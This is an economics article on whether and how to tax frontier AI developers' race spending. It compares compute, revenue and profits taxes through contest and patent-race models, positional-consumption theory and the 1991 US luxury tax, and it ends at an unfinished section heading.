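# Corrective taxation of frontier AI development: taxing compute, revenue or profits

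## Why rival AI developers may spend too much

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A corrective tax on frontier AI development is meant to make them spend less on outdoing one another. Much of their money goes on compute, the computing power used for training, which builds or improves a model, and for inference, which runs it for users. The case for a tax starts from a suspicion that part of this spending does little except improve a company's position relative to its rivals. If only a few companies will end up with most of the market, each has a reason to spend heavily to be among them, and its rivals have a reason to match it. They may then finish in much the same order as if all of them had spent less.

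Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital expenditure of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds Oracle and puts the five companies' forecast for 2026 at about 2.4% of US GDP, up from 0.6% in 2022. Both totals cover all the companies' capital spending worldwide, including Amazon's warehouses, so they overstate spending on AI. They also include data centre capacity that the companies rent to other developers. High spending is not in itself evidence of waste, since railways and power grids were expensive too.

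### Externalities and the taxes that correct them

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person who chose it. For example, when a developer runs a data centre on gas turbines, the neighbours breathe the exhaust and the developer does not pay them for it. The English economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a tax could correct this problem. A corrective, or Pigouvian, tax equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. It aims to bring the activity to the right level, which is seldom zero. If each hour of turbine use did $500 of damage to the neighbours' health, a tax of $500 an hour would lead the developer to run the turbines only when the hour was worth more than the fuel and the damage together.

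Some externalities are benefits. A spillover is a benefit of a firm's research that others receive without paying. For example, when a developer publishes a cheaper way to train models, its competitors' costs also fall. A company that cannot charge for such benefits tends to do too little of the research that produces them, and the matching remedy is a subsidy.

The argument about AI centres on a different externality, the positional externality, which is the loss that one party causes others by improving its own rank when payoffs depend on rank. The economist Robert Frank illustrates it with job interviews in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (2004). If some candidates start to wear expensive tailored suits, the others look worse by comparison and may have to buy such suits too. Once everybody has done so, each candidate's chance of getting the job is the same as before. In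 AI, when a new model takes first place in a ranking of coding ability, the previous leader may lose customers even though its own model works as well as before. Frank's *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005) compares the pattern to a military arms race, in which both countries pay for more weapons and neither is safer.

### When a rival's loss is a loss to society

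Not every sale a developer takes from a competitor is a harm to set against the developer's gain, and much of the economics of this subject depends on recognizing this.

Suppose developer A spends $4bn on a training run. The improved model draws away customers who had been bringing developer B $10bn a year in profit, and A serves them at the same price and running cost. After a year, A is $6bn better off and B is $10bn worse off. The $10bn has only moved from B to A. Economists call such gains taken from rivals "business stealing". Society has used $4bn of engineers' time, electricity and equipment to get a better model. It gains $3bn overall if the improvement is worth $7bn to customers, but loses $3bn if the improvement is worth only $1bn. Developer A makes $6bn either way, so it has the same incentive to go ahead.

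Price competition works similarly. When A cuts its price and B has to follow, each dollar B loses on its existing sales is a dollar its customers keep. When A orders more chips and bids up their price, other buyers lose what the chip makers gain. In textbook conditions, these effects cancel and call for no tax. Heavy borrowing is a further, separate reason to worry about the race, because it can stop the effects from cancelling. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, models a bust in which indebted AI firms have to sell off specialised hardware, with losses that grow with the debt.

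Frank has compared some highly paid occupations to a crowded gold field, where a newcomer mostly finds gold that somebody else would have found. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Frank's own testimony contradicts this comparison. Frank also testified that a slightly more talented chief executive can add hundreds of millions of dollars to a large company's profits, which the commentary takes as a good reason to pay more for small differences in talent. It adds that the companies are not drawing on a shared resource, because each owns what its hires work on.

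Part of this applies to AI. A small improvement in a model that thousands of companies use may well be worth a great deal. But the commentary measures value by the employer's profit, and business stealing can make profit a poor measure of value. The point about ownership applies less well, because nobody owns next year's customers.

### Three developers and a fixed prize

A contest is a competition in which every entrant pays its own costs, win or lose, and spending more raises its chance of winning or its share of the prize. Developers that each train an expensive model in the hope of leading the market for coding assistants are in a contest, because those that fail to win customers do not get the training money back. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, begins by contrasting the study of contests with the economics of trading rights that are already well defined. The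 main tool is the contest success function, which converts all contestants' spending into each one's probability of winning, or into each one's share if the prize is divided. *An Introduction to Contests*, a textbook, covers both cases together and includes patent races among its examples.

Take the simplest such rule, in which a developer's share of the prize equals its share of total spending. Let V be the prize, x one developer's spending and X the spending of all developers together. The developer's profit is

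V · x/X − x.

One more dollar of spending then brings in V(X − x)/X² dollars. It pays to go on spending as long as this is more than one dollar and to stop when it is exactly one. With n identical developers, that point comes at

x = V(n − 1)/n².

With three developers and a prize of $90bn, each developer spends $90bn × 2/9 = $20bn, for a total of $60bn. Each receives a third of the prize, $30bn, and keeps $10bn of it as profit.

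If all three spent a tenth as much, their shares would not change, because each would still account for a third of the total, and together they would save $54bn. But this outcome is unstable. When each developer spends $2bn, an additional dollar of spending brings in ten dollars. If the other two stayed at $2bn, a developer would do best by spending about $15bn.

| | Spending | Part of the prize | Profit |
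|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | $20bn each | $30bn each | $10bn each |
| All three hold back | $2bn each | $30bn each | $28bn each |
| One breaks ranks | $15bn | $71bn | $56bn |
| The two that still hold back | $2bn each | $9.5bn each | $7.5bn each |

A developer that alone raises its spending doubles its profit and cuts each rival's by almost three quarters. The rivals respond, and spending climbs back to $20bn each. This can happen without anyone being foolish or badly informed. All three developers can see the whole table and would prefer its second row, but Frank notes that private agreements to limit positional spending are often impractical. Competitors who tried to make one might also face scrutiny from competition authorities.

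When each of the three developers spends $20bn, the last dollar one of them spends brings it exactly one dollar of prize money. Because the prize is fixed, that money comes from the other two developers, 50 cents from each, and their loss is the positional externality. More entrants make the group worse off because total spending on the same prize rises. Two developers would spend $45bn between them, ten would spend $81bn, and the total approaches the full $90bn as the number grows.

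The example counts all $60bn as resources used up, which probably overstates the waste. If $15bn of it were the chip makers' profit, that part would also be a transfer, from developers to the chip makers' shareholders. Society loses only the labour, electricity and materials that could have gone to something else.

### Why real spending may be too high or too low

A fixed prize is an extreme assumption, because it implies that spending $60bn on research and computing produces no more value for the world than spending $6bn. In reality the extra money also improves models, and some of the benefit goes to people outside the contest. If the additional $54bn gave users and other companies benefits worth more than $54bn, the race would leave the developers worse off but benefit everyone else, although a total between $6bn and $60bn might be better still.

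Whether developers spend more or less than the efficient amount depends on which of two effects is larger. Business stealing raises spending because a developer counts the profit it takes from rivals as a gain and ignores their loss. Spillovers and the value users get beyond what they pay reduce spending because the developer does not take those benefits into account.

Some invented figures show how business stealing and spillovers combine. A developer spends until its last dollar brings in one dollar, of which 70 cents come from rivals and 30 cents are new value. That last dollar of spending also gives users 20 cents of benefit that they do not pay for and gives other companies 30 cents' worth of know-how. Society then receives 80 cents for a dollar of resources, so the developer is spending too much, and a corrective tax would be somewhere near 20 cents on the dollar. If the know-how were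 worth 60 cents instead, society would receive $1.10, the developer would be spending too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. Business stealing is 70 cents in both cases, so showing that it exists does not settle whether a tax is needed.

Commentators disagree about whether AI developers spend too much or too little. Stanford Economic Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026) says AI firms invest mainly to stay ahead of rivals in capturing short-lived profits. It adds that cheap competitors such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek could reduce the reward for innovation and still make all firms race harder, for fear of falling behind the frontier. Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) argues that private companies invest too little because large models lack the network effects that protected earlier technology platforms, so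 developers capture little of the value they create.

Neither article measures the two forces, and Caixin Global relies on a fact that can support either conclusion, which is that customers are not tied to one model. Such customers pay less for a model and so keep more of its value, but a rival can also win them easily.

Economists at the BIS conclude that AI developers overspend. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, describes their finding that as competition drives investment up, the AI sector's surplus, meaning its total payoffs minus its investment costs, falls. This finding alone doesn't establish overspending, because the surplus leaves out what customers gain. The three developers' combined profit also falls as they race, from $84bn to $30bn, and it would fall by the same amount if their customers were gaining hundreds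 of billions. Overspending has to be judged against the return to society. *The AI investment race* attempts that comparison and estimates about 50% too much investment in its cautious baseline.

Wachter and Wachter reason that if companies invest so much and the last dollar just breaks even, they must expect an enormous rise in productivity. But their model treats the AI sector as a single investor, which has no rivals to steal business from. In the contest above, the last dollar also just breaks even, and it produces nothing. Strong demand is also ambiguous evidence of AI's value, because some of the demand for cloud capacity comes from the contestants themselves. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that the company still had more demand than it could supply, as Chittum reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). That suggests that much of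 the new capacity will do paid work. However, Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on large commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use its chips.

All of this leaves aside the danger that developers in a hurry will cut corners on safety. Wioletta Dziuda and other researchers at the University of Chicago find that this danger grows with the number of competing firms.

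### Compute, revenue or profits

If developers do overspend on balance, a government still has to decide what to tax. A compute tax falls on the amount or cost of computing power, or on the chips and data centres that supply it, so it makes competing more expensive. A revenue tax falls on sales with no deduction for costs, so it reduces the reward for winning. A profits tax falls on revenue minus the costs the law lets a company deduct, so its effect on the race depends on how much of its spending a developer can deduct and how soon.

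## One research contest under three taxes

The contest between three developers for a $90bn prize is simple enough to work out exactly what each tax would do. Without a tax, each developer spends $20bn and keeps $10bn as profit. Now suppose that a government takes a fraction r of all prize money and charges c dollars of tax on every dollar of spending. If one developer spends x and all of them together spend X, that developer's profit is

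(1 − r) · V · x/X − (1 + c) · x.

The revenue tax reduces the first term and the spending tax raises the second. The spending tax represents a compute tax here, on the assumption that developers buy only compute.

One more dollar of spending still brings in V(X − x)/X² dollars of prize money, but the developer keeps only the fraction 1 − r of it, and the dollar now costs 1 + c. The developer stops where what it keeps equals what it pays. With n identical developers, each therefore spends

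x = V(n − 1)/n² × (1 − r)/(1 + c).

The part before the multiplication sign is what each developer would spend without taxes, $20bn in the example. A 25% revenue tax multiplies this amount by 0.75, and a 33⅓% spending tax divides it by 1.333, which has the same effect. Either tax therefore reduces each developer's spending to $15bn.

A profits tax at rate t takes the fraction t of the prize money and gives back the same fraction of the costs the developer deducts, so it works like a revenue tax combined with a spending subsidy at the same rate. Putting r = t and c = −t into the formula gives (1 − t)/(1 − t), which is one, so the tax has no effect on spending. The spending that maximizes a developer's whole profit also maximizes 75% of it. This result holds only if developers can deduct all their costs and the government refunds the fraction t of any loss.

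The table is an original calculation from these formulas, in billions of dollars.

| | Spending, each | Tax, each | Profit after tax, each | Tax revenue, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 25% revenue tax | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 33⅓% spending tax | 15 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 25% profits tax, full deduction and refunds | 20 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

### Same spending, different profits

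When each developer spends $15bn, its last dollar of spending brings in $1.33 of prize money. Under the revenue tax, the developer pays 33 cents of that in tax and keeps a dollar, which just covers the dollar it spent. Under the spending tax, it keeps the whole $1.33, but the dollar of spending costs it $1.33 including the tax. In both cases it has no reason to spend more or less.

This match doesn't depend on the simple rule for dividing the prize. Call a developer's prize money M and its spending S, whatever the link between them. Its profit after both taxes is

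(1 − r)M − (1 + c)S = (1 + c) × [ (1 − r)/(1 + c) × M − S ].

Multiplying a profit by a fixed number does not change which choice gives the most profit, so the revenue tax r and the spending tax c affect behaviour only through the ratio (1 − r)/(1 + c). This also holds if the developers differ in size or if luck decides part of the outcome. A revenue tax of r therefore has the same effect on behaviour as a spending tax of r/(1 − r). Halving spending takes a 50% revenue tax or a 100% spending tax, and cutting each developer's spending to $2bn takes a 90% revenue tax or a 900% spending tax.

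The developers still prefer the spending tax because the number in front of the brackets is 1.333 under that tax and one under the revenue tax. Each developer's profit is therefore a third higher under the spending tax, at $10bn instead of $7.5bn. The government's extra $7.5bn under the revenue tax comes entirely out of the three developers' profits.

More surprisingly, the spending tax leaves profits unchanged. Each developer used to spend $20bn on the race. It now spends $15bn on the race and $5bn on tax, and still gets a third of the prize. Corchón's general formula for contestants' profit does not include the unit cost of effort, because contestants buy proportionately less effort when it costs more. The government collects $15bn in total, which the developers would otherwise have spent competing with one another.

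### Profits taxes with partial deductions

Few tax systems let a company deduct exactly what it spends. If a developer can deduct a fraction d of its spending, its spending is $20bn multiplied by

(1 − t)/(1 − td).

If spending is fully deductible, d is one and the tax rate drops out, as before. If none is deductible, d is zero, the multiplier is 1 − t, and the profits tax is equivalent to a revenue tax. A 25% tax that allows half of the spending as a deduction falls in between and reduces each developer's spending to about $17.1bn.

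The rules on deductions can matter more for a corrective tax than its rate, because a profits tax can increase research spending when deductions exceed costs. Some governments allow such deductions to encourage research. Under the formula, if developers could deduct $1.20 for each dollar of cost, a 25% profits tax would raise each developer's spending to about $21.4bn, and a higher rate would raise it further.

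### Tullock's contest, and taxes without a burden

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a more general version of this sharing rule in 1980, while studying rent-seeking, which is spending to capture wealth that already exists, for example by lobbying for a monopoly licence. His rule raises each contestant's spending to a power ε and divides the prize in proportion to the results. With ε equal to one, each contestant's share of the prize equals its share of spending, as in the example. A low ε means that spending has little influence on who wins. For ε up to one, Corchón's survey gives each contestant's spending as ε times the figure in the example. With ε at one half, the three developers would each spend $10bn and keep $20bn. A 25% revenue tax or the matching spending tax would still cut their spending by a quarter.

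Glazer and Konrad (1999), in *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, study how taxes on realised profits and on rent-seeking expenditure affect such contests. They consider contests in which the highest bidder wins and contests in which each firm's chance of winning is proportional to its spending. They derive conditions under which taxes raise revenue without reducing rent-seeking effort, imposing a tax burden or lowering firms' profits.

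The table above reproduces these outcomes for the proportional rule, but no single tax in it produces all of them. The profits tax leaves effort unchanged and takes $2.5bn from each developer. The spending tax leaves profits unchanged, but only because effort falls. The prize is fixed at $90bn, which goes to pay for the race, to the developers' profits or to the government, so the government can gain only if one of the other two loses. "No burden" therefore counts in the tax's favour when the spending it displaces was wasteful, and less so when that spending was producing something.

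If the firm that spends the most always wins, even a revenue tax need not reduce the contestants' expected profits. Identical firms then spend as much in total as the prize is worth, on average, so none of them expects a profit. A 25% revenue tax reduces the prize from $90bn to $67.5bn. The firms' expected spending falls by the same amount, their expected profit stays at zero, and the government collects $22.5bn. Whether a revenue tax reduces developers' profits or their spending on the race therefore depends on how decisive spending is.

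*Carrots and Sticks*, by Minchuk and Sela, compares taxes on winnings with taxes on effort in highest-bidder contests where contestants are not fully informed about one another. When the cost of effort is linear, the organiser does better by taxing the winner's payoff than by taxing effort or not taxing at all. In one version, the organiser wants to maximise effort plus tax receipts. The three-developer example gives the same ranking on that measure, with a total of $67.5bn under the revenue tax and $60bn under the spending tax or no tax. But this organiser wants contestants to try hard, whereas a government worried about a race would count most of that effort as a cost.

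The profits tax is neutral only if developers that lose money get refunds. When three developers share the market, they all make a profit, so no refunds are needed. If one developer takes the whole $90bn, the other two lose $20bn each. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*, solve a two-player contest in which winner and loser bear different costs. For a $90bn prize, their formula gives spending of $22.5bn per developer without a tax and about $20.8bn with a 25% profits tax that refunds nothing. With three developers, the same tax modestly reduces spending, from $20bn each to about $17.4bn.

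### Patent races, where speed has a value

With a fixed prize, the best amount of spending is as close to zero as possible, and no tax is high enough. Economists who study patent races assume, more realistically, that a discovery is worth more if it comes sooner. In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm makes a single investment at the start, and a larger investment gives it a better chance of success at every moment afterwards. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Loury found that when more firms join, each invests less but the discovery comes sooner. He also found that a given number of firms invest more than is efficient if the prize equals the discovery's value to society. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) groups Loury's paper with Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz's 1980 work as early research that relates the number and size of competitors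 to the speed of research through one investment decision.

A simple version of such a race gives the corrective tax a definite size. Suppose that each $1bn invested adds one percentage point to a developer's yearly rate of success, that the prize is again $90bn, and that developers discount the future at 10% a year. In billions of dollars, a developer's expected profit is then

90 · x/(X + 10) − x.

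The 10 stands for the cost of waiting and has the same effect as an extra contestant that spends $10bn and never wins the prize. If waiting cost nothing, the 10 would disappear and the race would be the same as the fixed-prize contest. More generally, Chowdhury and Sheremeta credit Baye and Hoppe (2003) with working out when patent races and Tullock's contest are strategically equivalent.

If the discovery is also worth $90bn to society, the best total investment is $20bn, with an average wait of five years. Three competing developers invest $54.6bn and cut the average wait to about 22 months, but the benefit of the earlier discovery is less than the additional $34.6bn it costs. A revenue tax of 57% or a spending tax of 133% would reduce investment to $20bn.

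These rates depend heavily on the assumption that society's gain equals the winner's. The right tax falls as the discovery's value to society rises. It reaches zero when that value is about $418bn, or 4.6 times the prize, and above that a subsidy would be better.

In this version, the spending tax is also no longer painless for developers. It cuts each developer's expected profit from $7.1bn to $4.4bn, because a slower race delays the prize. The revenue tax cuts it further, to $1.9bn. The two taxes still produce the same investment, because the argument about the ratio did not rely on a fixed prize.

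A single decision at the start is a crude model of AI development, because companies can see one another's releases and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh describe later patent-race models in which firms respond to their rivals' progress and may become discouraged if they fall behind. A tax introduced halfway through such a race could affect a leader and a laggard quite differently, and none of the formulas here account for that difference.

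### How taxes change the number of developers

The analysis so far has assumed three developers under every tax. But a tax that lowers profits may lead some companies not to compete. Corchón models this choice by giving each potential contestant another activity with a known return. Companies enter the contest until it pays no better than that activity.

Suppose the alternative pays $9bn. Without taxes, three developers enter and make $10bn each. A fourth would reduce each developer's profit to $5.6bn, so it stays out. The next table, also an original calculation in billions of dollars, shows the effect of taxes that apply to the AI contest but not to the alternative.

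| | Developers | Total spending | Profit after tax, each | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 3 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| 25% revenue tax | 2 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 22.5 |
| 33⅓% spending tax | 3 | 45 | 10 | 15 |
| 25% profits tax | 2 | 45 | 16.9 | 11.3 |

The revenue tax would leave three developers with only $7.5bn each, so one drops out, and total spending falls much further than under the spending tax. The profits tax also drives out one developer. The two that stay each spend more than before, $22.5bn, but total spending falls by a quarter. If the same profits tax applied to the alternative, its return would drop to $6.75bn and all three developers would stay. So a general corporate tax and a special tax on AI profits can have different effects even at the same rate.

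The ranking changes again if the barrier to entry is an upfront cost rather than a better opportunity elsewhere. Suppose a developer must spend $9bn on its first competitive model before any further spending improves its position. The spending tax raises this entry cost to $12bn, more than the $10bn a third developer could earn, so one developer leaves. Under a profits tax that lets developers deduct the entry cost, the third developer keeps 75% of its $1bn profit and stays. The revenue tax drives one developer out with either barrier.

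In *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, Cornes and Hartley (2002) caution against treating contestants as identical. Differences between contestants can reduce the share of the prize that a small contest uses up. This effect disappears in large contests, but AI development has only a few leading companies.

Katz and Rosenberg (2000), in *Some implications of corporate taxation for rent-seeking activity*, find profits taxes much less neutral. In their analysis, corporate taxation tends to reduce rent-seeking significantly and favours established firms over new firms and firms without profits. The tax rules may keep new corporations out completely, leaving a few profitable, established contestants. They suggest that patent races may be affected in the same way. Their findings fit the calculation for losses without refunds. Google can deduct the cost of training a model from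 its advertising profits, while a start-up with no other income has nothing to deduct it from.

Having fewer developers is not necessarily better. In the fixed-prize contest, each developer spends less when there are more of them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead models labs that share a risk of catastrophe, and finds that each lab races harder when there are more of them. That model assumes that the industry's total risk at a given research effort does not depend on the number of labs. Neither model includes the higher prices customers might pay if fewer companies competed.

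### What breaks the match between the taxes

The spending tax matches the revenue tax only if it covers everything a developer spends to win, including researchers, data and advertising as well as compute. If half of a developer's costs fall outside a 33⅓% compute tax, the tax raises the cost of competing by a sixth at most, and spending falls to about $17.1bn instead of $15bn. Switching from compute to researchers would weaken the tax further. A revenue tax avoids this problem because it takes the same share of the reward however the developer spent its money.

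The revenue tax is less effective when part of the reward is not taxable revenue. Suppose half of the prize comes from sales in countries that do not levy the tax, or from cheaper coding inside the developer's other businesses. The 25% revenue tax then takes only an eighth of the whole prize, and each developer spends $17.5bn. A wish to be first for reasons other than money has a similar effect, because the tax does not reduce the satisfaction of winning. The spending tax makes it more expensive to pursue all of these rewards.

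The taxes can also differ in geographic reach. A country can tax what foreign developers sell to its residents, but it has less power to tax data centres abroad. If a 33⅓% spending tax reaches only two of the three developers, Corchón's formulas for unequal contestants imply that those two cut their spending from $20bn to $13.4bn each, while the third raises its spending to $22.3bn and increases its share of the prize from 33% to 45%. Total spending still falls, from $60bn to $49.1bn, so the tax slows the race somewhat, but it also shifts part of the market to the untaxed developer.

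A revenue tax can also cover too much. Google and Microsoft earn large sums from products that have little to do with the AI race, and a tax office may struggle to separate that revenue from the rest. *Optimal Taxation with Rent-Seeking* deals with the same difficulty in personal income tax, where the government sees total income but not how much came from rent-seeking. If rent-seekers mainly harm one another, the best correction is smaller than the Pigouvian rate that would apply if the government could single out rent-seeking income. It is larger if they mainly reduce the returns to ordinary work. The result applies to companies only by analogy, but a contest in which developers mostly take customers from one another resembles the first case, where the correction is smaller.

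## Taxing status goods, and how AI developers differ from consumers

Most of the theory of taxing competition for rank comes from research on consumers. Someone who buys a bigger car makes the neighbours' cars look smaller, and some of the neighbours then spend more. Economists have a standard formula for the corrective tax, and researchers have used several surveys to try to measure the number that goes into it. The United States also taxed a few luxury goods in 1991, although for other reasons. AI developers have different motives from car buyers, and those motives affect which tax would slow them down.

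### The standard formula

Ljungqvist and Uhlig, in *Tax Policy and Aggregate Demand Management Under Catching Up with the Joneses*, use a simple model in which a consumer's well-being depends on

c − αC.

Here c is the consumer's own spending, C is everyone's average spending, and α is a number between zero and one that measures how much the comparison matters. If α is 0.4 and everybody spends $100,000 a year, each person feels as well off as someone who spends $60,000 and makes no comparisons. Consumers dislike working but do it to earn the money they spend, and they don't compare their free time with anyone else's.

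When one consumer earns and spends another dollar, c rises by a dollar and C hardly moves, because one person is a tiny part of the average. When everyone does it, C also rises by a dollar and each person gains only 1 − α. Write u for the value of one more dollar of c − αC, and k for the burden of the work that earns a dollar. Without a tax, consumers work until u = k. With an income tax at rate τ, they work until

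(1 − τ)u = k.

The best outcome for all of them together is where

(1 − α)u = k,

so an income tax of τ = α brings them to exactly that point. The government hands the money back in equal amounts, which means that the tax lowers the reward for extra work without taking spending power from consumers as a group.

A consumption tax can have the same effect as the income tax. At rate s, a dollar of earnings buys goods worth 1/(1 + s), and setting this equal to 1 − α gives s = α/(1 − α). With α at 0.4, the right income tax is 40% and the right consumption tax is 67%. Under either tax, someone who earns an extra $100 pays $40 in tax and gets $60 worth of goods. The same arithmetic links the revenue tax r and the spending tax r/(1 − r) in the research contest.

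The right tax rate depends only on α, but how much the tax reduces work and consumption also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under the common assumption of logarithmic utility, Ljungqvist and Uhlig's formula implies that a 40% tax reduces both by 40%. People still prefer the result, because they have more free time and nobody has fallen behind anyone else. If extra consumption loses its value twice as fast, the same tax reduces both by a little under a quarter.

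Ljungqvist and Uhlig also consider people who compare themselves with last year's average. Today's spending then does its harm a year later, so the best long-run tax rate is slightly lower, at 38% rather than 40% if people value next year at 95% of this year. Instead of staying constant, the best rate now rises in booms, when high spending sets a standard that people will struggle to match later, and falls in recessions.

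### How strongly people compare

Researchers usually estimate α by asking people to choose between imaginary societies. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, asked 325 students in Costa Rica where an imagined grandchild would be most content. One question compared a society where the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month (about $1,000 at the time) and the average was 360,000 with one where the grandchild earned 288,000 and the average was 240,000. A student who chose the second society gave up 12,000 colones of the grandchild's income to lower the average by 120,000, which implies an α of at least 0.1. Repeating the question with different incomes narrowed down each student's α.

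The mean α was 0.40 when the researchers compared incomes by subtraction, as in the formula above, and 0.45 when they compared them by ratio. Few students were close to the mean. By the ratio measure, 44% had an α below 0.1 and 31% were at the top of the scale. The formula can still use the mean, because one person's purchase affects everybody who makes the comparison, however much each of them minds. But Alpizar and colleagues suspect that some of the extreme answers came from students who always picked the same society to avoid weighing the two.

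The students cared more about their relative position in cars and housing, with a median α between about 0.5 and 0.7, than in holidays or insurance, where the median was below a quarter. If people also compare their free time, the consumption tax becomes

(α − α₀)/(1 − α),

where α₀ measures the comparison of free time. With α at 0.4 and α₀ at 0.2, the right tax is 33% instead of 67%. Alpizar and colleagues calculate taxes of 28–67% on cars and housing, depending on their assumptions, and see no need for one on insurance. They caution that a questionnaire makes every good equally visible, while in life the neighbours see the car and not the insurance policy.

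Other surveys also found that people care about their relative position. *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?*, which used a representative Swedish sample, found that income and cars were highly positional, while leisure and car safety might not be positional at all. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany whether they would prefer €3,000 a month while others had €2,000, or €4,000 while others had €6,000. The lower income and higher rank appealed to 32.8% of them. In the subtraction model, this choice requires an α above 0.25, so the typical German α may be lower than the Costa Rican one, although one question cannot give an average. People who said they often compare themselves with others were more likely to choose rank, which supports the usual interpretation of such answers.

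Estimates can also come from reported happiness. Arrow and Dasgupta (2009), in *Conspicuous Consumption, Inconspicuous Leisure*, cite American survey data in which a rise in everyone's income adds two-thirds as much to a person's well-being as the same rise in that person's income alone. This corresponds to an α of one third, or a consumption tax of 50%.

### Frank's progressive consumption tax

The example of the interview suits comes from Robert Frank's work on positional externalities. Frank would tax all of a household's consumption, at rates that rise with its spending. McClure and Lee (2024) oppose his plan in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, but describe it in detail. A household would subtract its savings, the tax itself and $30,000 from its income, and pay tax on the rest. The rate starts at 20%, reaches 34% at $100,000 of taxable consumption,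 and is 70% between $500,000 and $1 million. A household with taxable consumption of $100,000 would owe $24,200.

By the standard formula, a 20% consumption tax corresponds to an α of 0.17 and a 70% tax to an α of 0.41. Frank's highest listed rate is therefore close to the rate the Costa Rican mean would imply for everyone, and most households would pay much less under his proposal.

Frank preferred this to a tax on named luxuries. He argued that politicians would waste a lot of effort quarrelling over the list and that the result would be arbitrary.

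### The American luxury tax of 1991

Congress drew up such a list in 1990. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, the law put a 10% tax on the first retail sale of cars above $30,000, boats above $100,000, private aircraft above $250,000, and furs and jewellery above $10,000. The tax applied only to the part of the price above the threshold, so the tax on a $300,000 yacht was $20,000, according to Maritime Reporter's *Luxury Tax Repeal Would Be Boost To Boat Builders* (1992).

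The luxury excise tax was meant to raise money from people with high incomes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CRS Report on Excise Taxation of Luxury Goods*. *Luxury Excise Tax on Passenger Vehicles* (Talley 2002) likewise attributes the tax on cars to the budget deficit. If the aim had been to correct status competition, a 10% rate would have been right for an α of just 0.09.

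Boat sales fell steeply. An industry source told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that Americans usually bought 12,000 to 13,000 boats a year costing more than $100,000. The recession had already cut this to about 9,000 before the tax began in January 1991, and sales then dropped to about 4,500. The tax alone is unlikely to have caused this second drop. It raised the price of a $300,000 yacht by less than 7%, so each 1% increase in price would have had to cut sales by more than 7%. The recession also continued, and Maritime Reporter found yacht builders hoping for a rush of customers who had delayed buying because they expected Congress to repeal the tax.

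GAO's *Tax Policy and Administration* (1992), a study by Congress's audit office, could not separate the tax's effect from other influences in any of the five markets. For example, a higher tax on fuel-inefficient cars had probably hurt car sales, and product liability costs had reduced aircraft sales during the 1980s.

Estimates of the damage varied widely. The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite Tax-the-Rich Plans, Congress May Repeal Luxury Tax* quoted a 1991 report by Congress's Joint Economic Committee, which put the loss at more than 9,000 jobs and the net cost to the government at nearly $20 million that year. Deseret News' *Luxury tax causes drop in sales, jobs* predicted more than 19,000 lost jobs and criticised official forecasters for expecting nearly $1.5 billion of revenue over five years without allowing for job losses. BoatTest, a boating publication hostile to the tax, cites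 a GAO figure of $168 million in revenue collected. These figures are compatible only if the lost jobs cost the government a lot in other tax revenue and benefit payments.

In 1993, Congress repealed the taxes on boats, aircraft, furs and jewellery, retroactive to 1 January. Supporters of repeal wanted to revive the boat industry. The same law raised income tax rates on high earners, which served the original purpose better. The tax on cars remained until a 1996 law began to phase it out.

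The episode is of limited use as a test of corrective taxation. A corrective tax is supposed to reduce purchases, so the fall in yacht sales would not count as a failure, although workers who lose their jobs in a recession may take a long time to find new ones. The tax's design was a clearer weakness, because buyers could avoid it by choosing a second-hand yacht or a larger house, and anyone who expected repeal had a reason to wait.

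### When status concern distorts nothing

Arrow and Dasgupta dispute the assumption that people who care about status must spend too much. Suppose that working hours are fixed and people decide only when to spend their money. Someone who spends $100 more this year has less to spend later. With α at 0.4, the comparison makes other people worse off by the equivalent of $40 this year and better off by $40 when the spender cuts back. If the later gain is worth as much as the earlier loss, after allowing for interest, the two cancel and there is no overspending for a tax to correct.

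In general, the two effects cancel if the harm from a dollar of average spending is always the same fraction of the benefit from a dollar of a person's own spending. Preferences of the form c − αC meet this condition, because the fraction is α at every level of spending. The preferences that justify a 40% income tax when people choose their hours therefore justify no tax when hours are fixed.

Arrow and Dasgupta do find too much work and consumption when people choose their hours and don't compare their leisure with other people's, as in the standard model. If people compare leisure as strongly as goods, the distortion disappears again, and if they compare leisure more strongly, they work too little. The formula with α₀ gives the same results, since the tax is zero when α and α₀ are equal and becomes a subsidy when α₀ is larger.

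These results might explain why people say in surveys that relative income matters to them but often don't act as if it does. Arrow and Dasgupta cite a study of a Dutch postcode lottery in which winning changed what the winners bought but had essentially no effect on their neighbours' consumption.

*Relative Concerns on Visible Consumption* answers part of the objection. If only some goods are visible, people buy too many of those and too few of the rest in the long run, even when their working hours are fixed. Frank's argument had always relied on such differences between goods.

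For AI developers, the case with fixed hours would correspond to a fixed sum of money to spend on this year's model or a later one. But their spending has grown rapidly since 2022, and they can also draw on outside investors. A race can therefore pull in resources from the rest of the economy, just as consumers in the standard model give up free time.

### Luxury buyers and innovation

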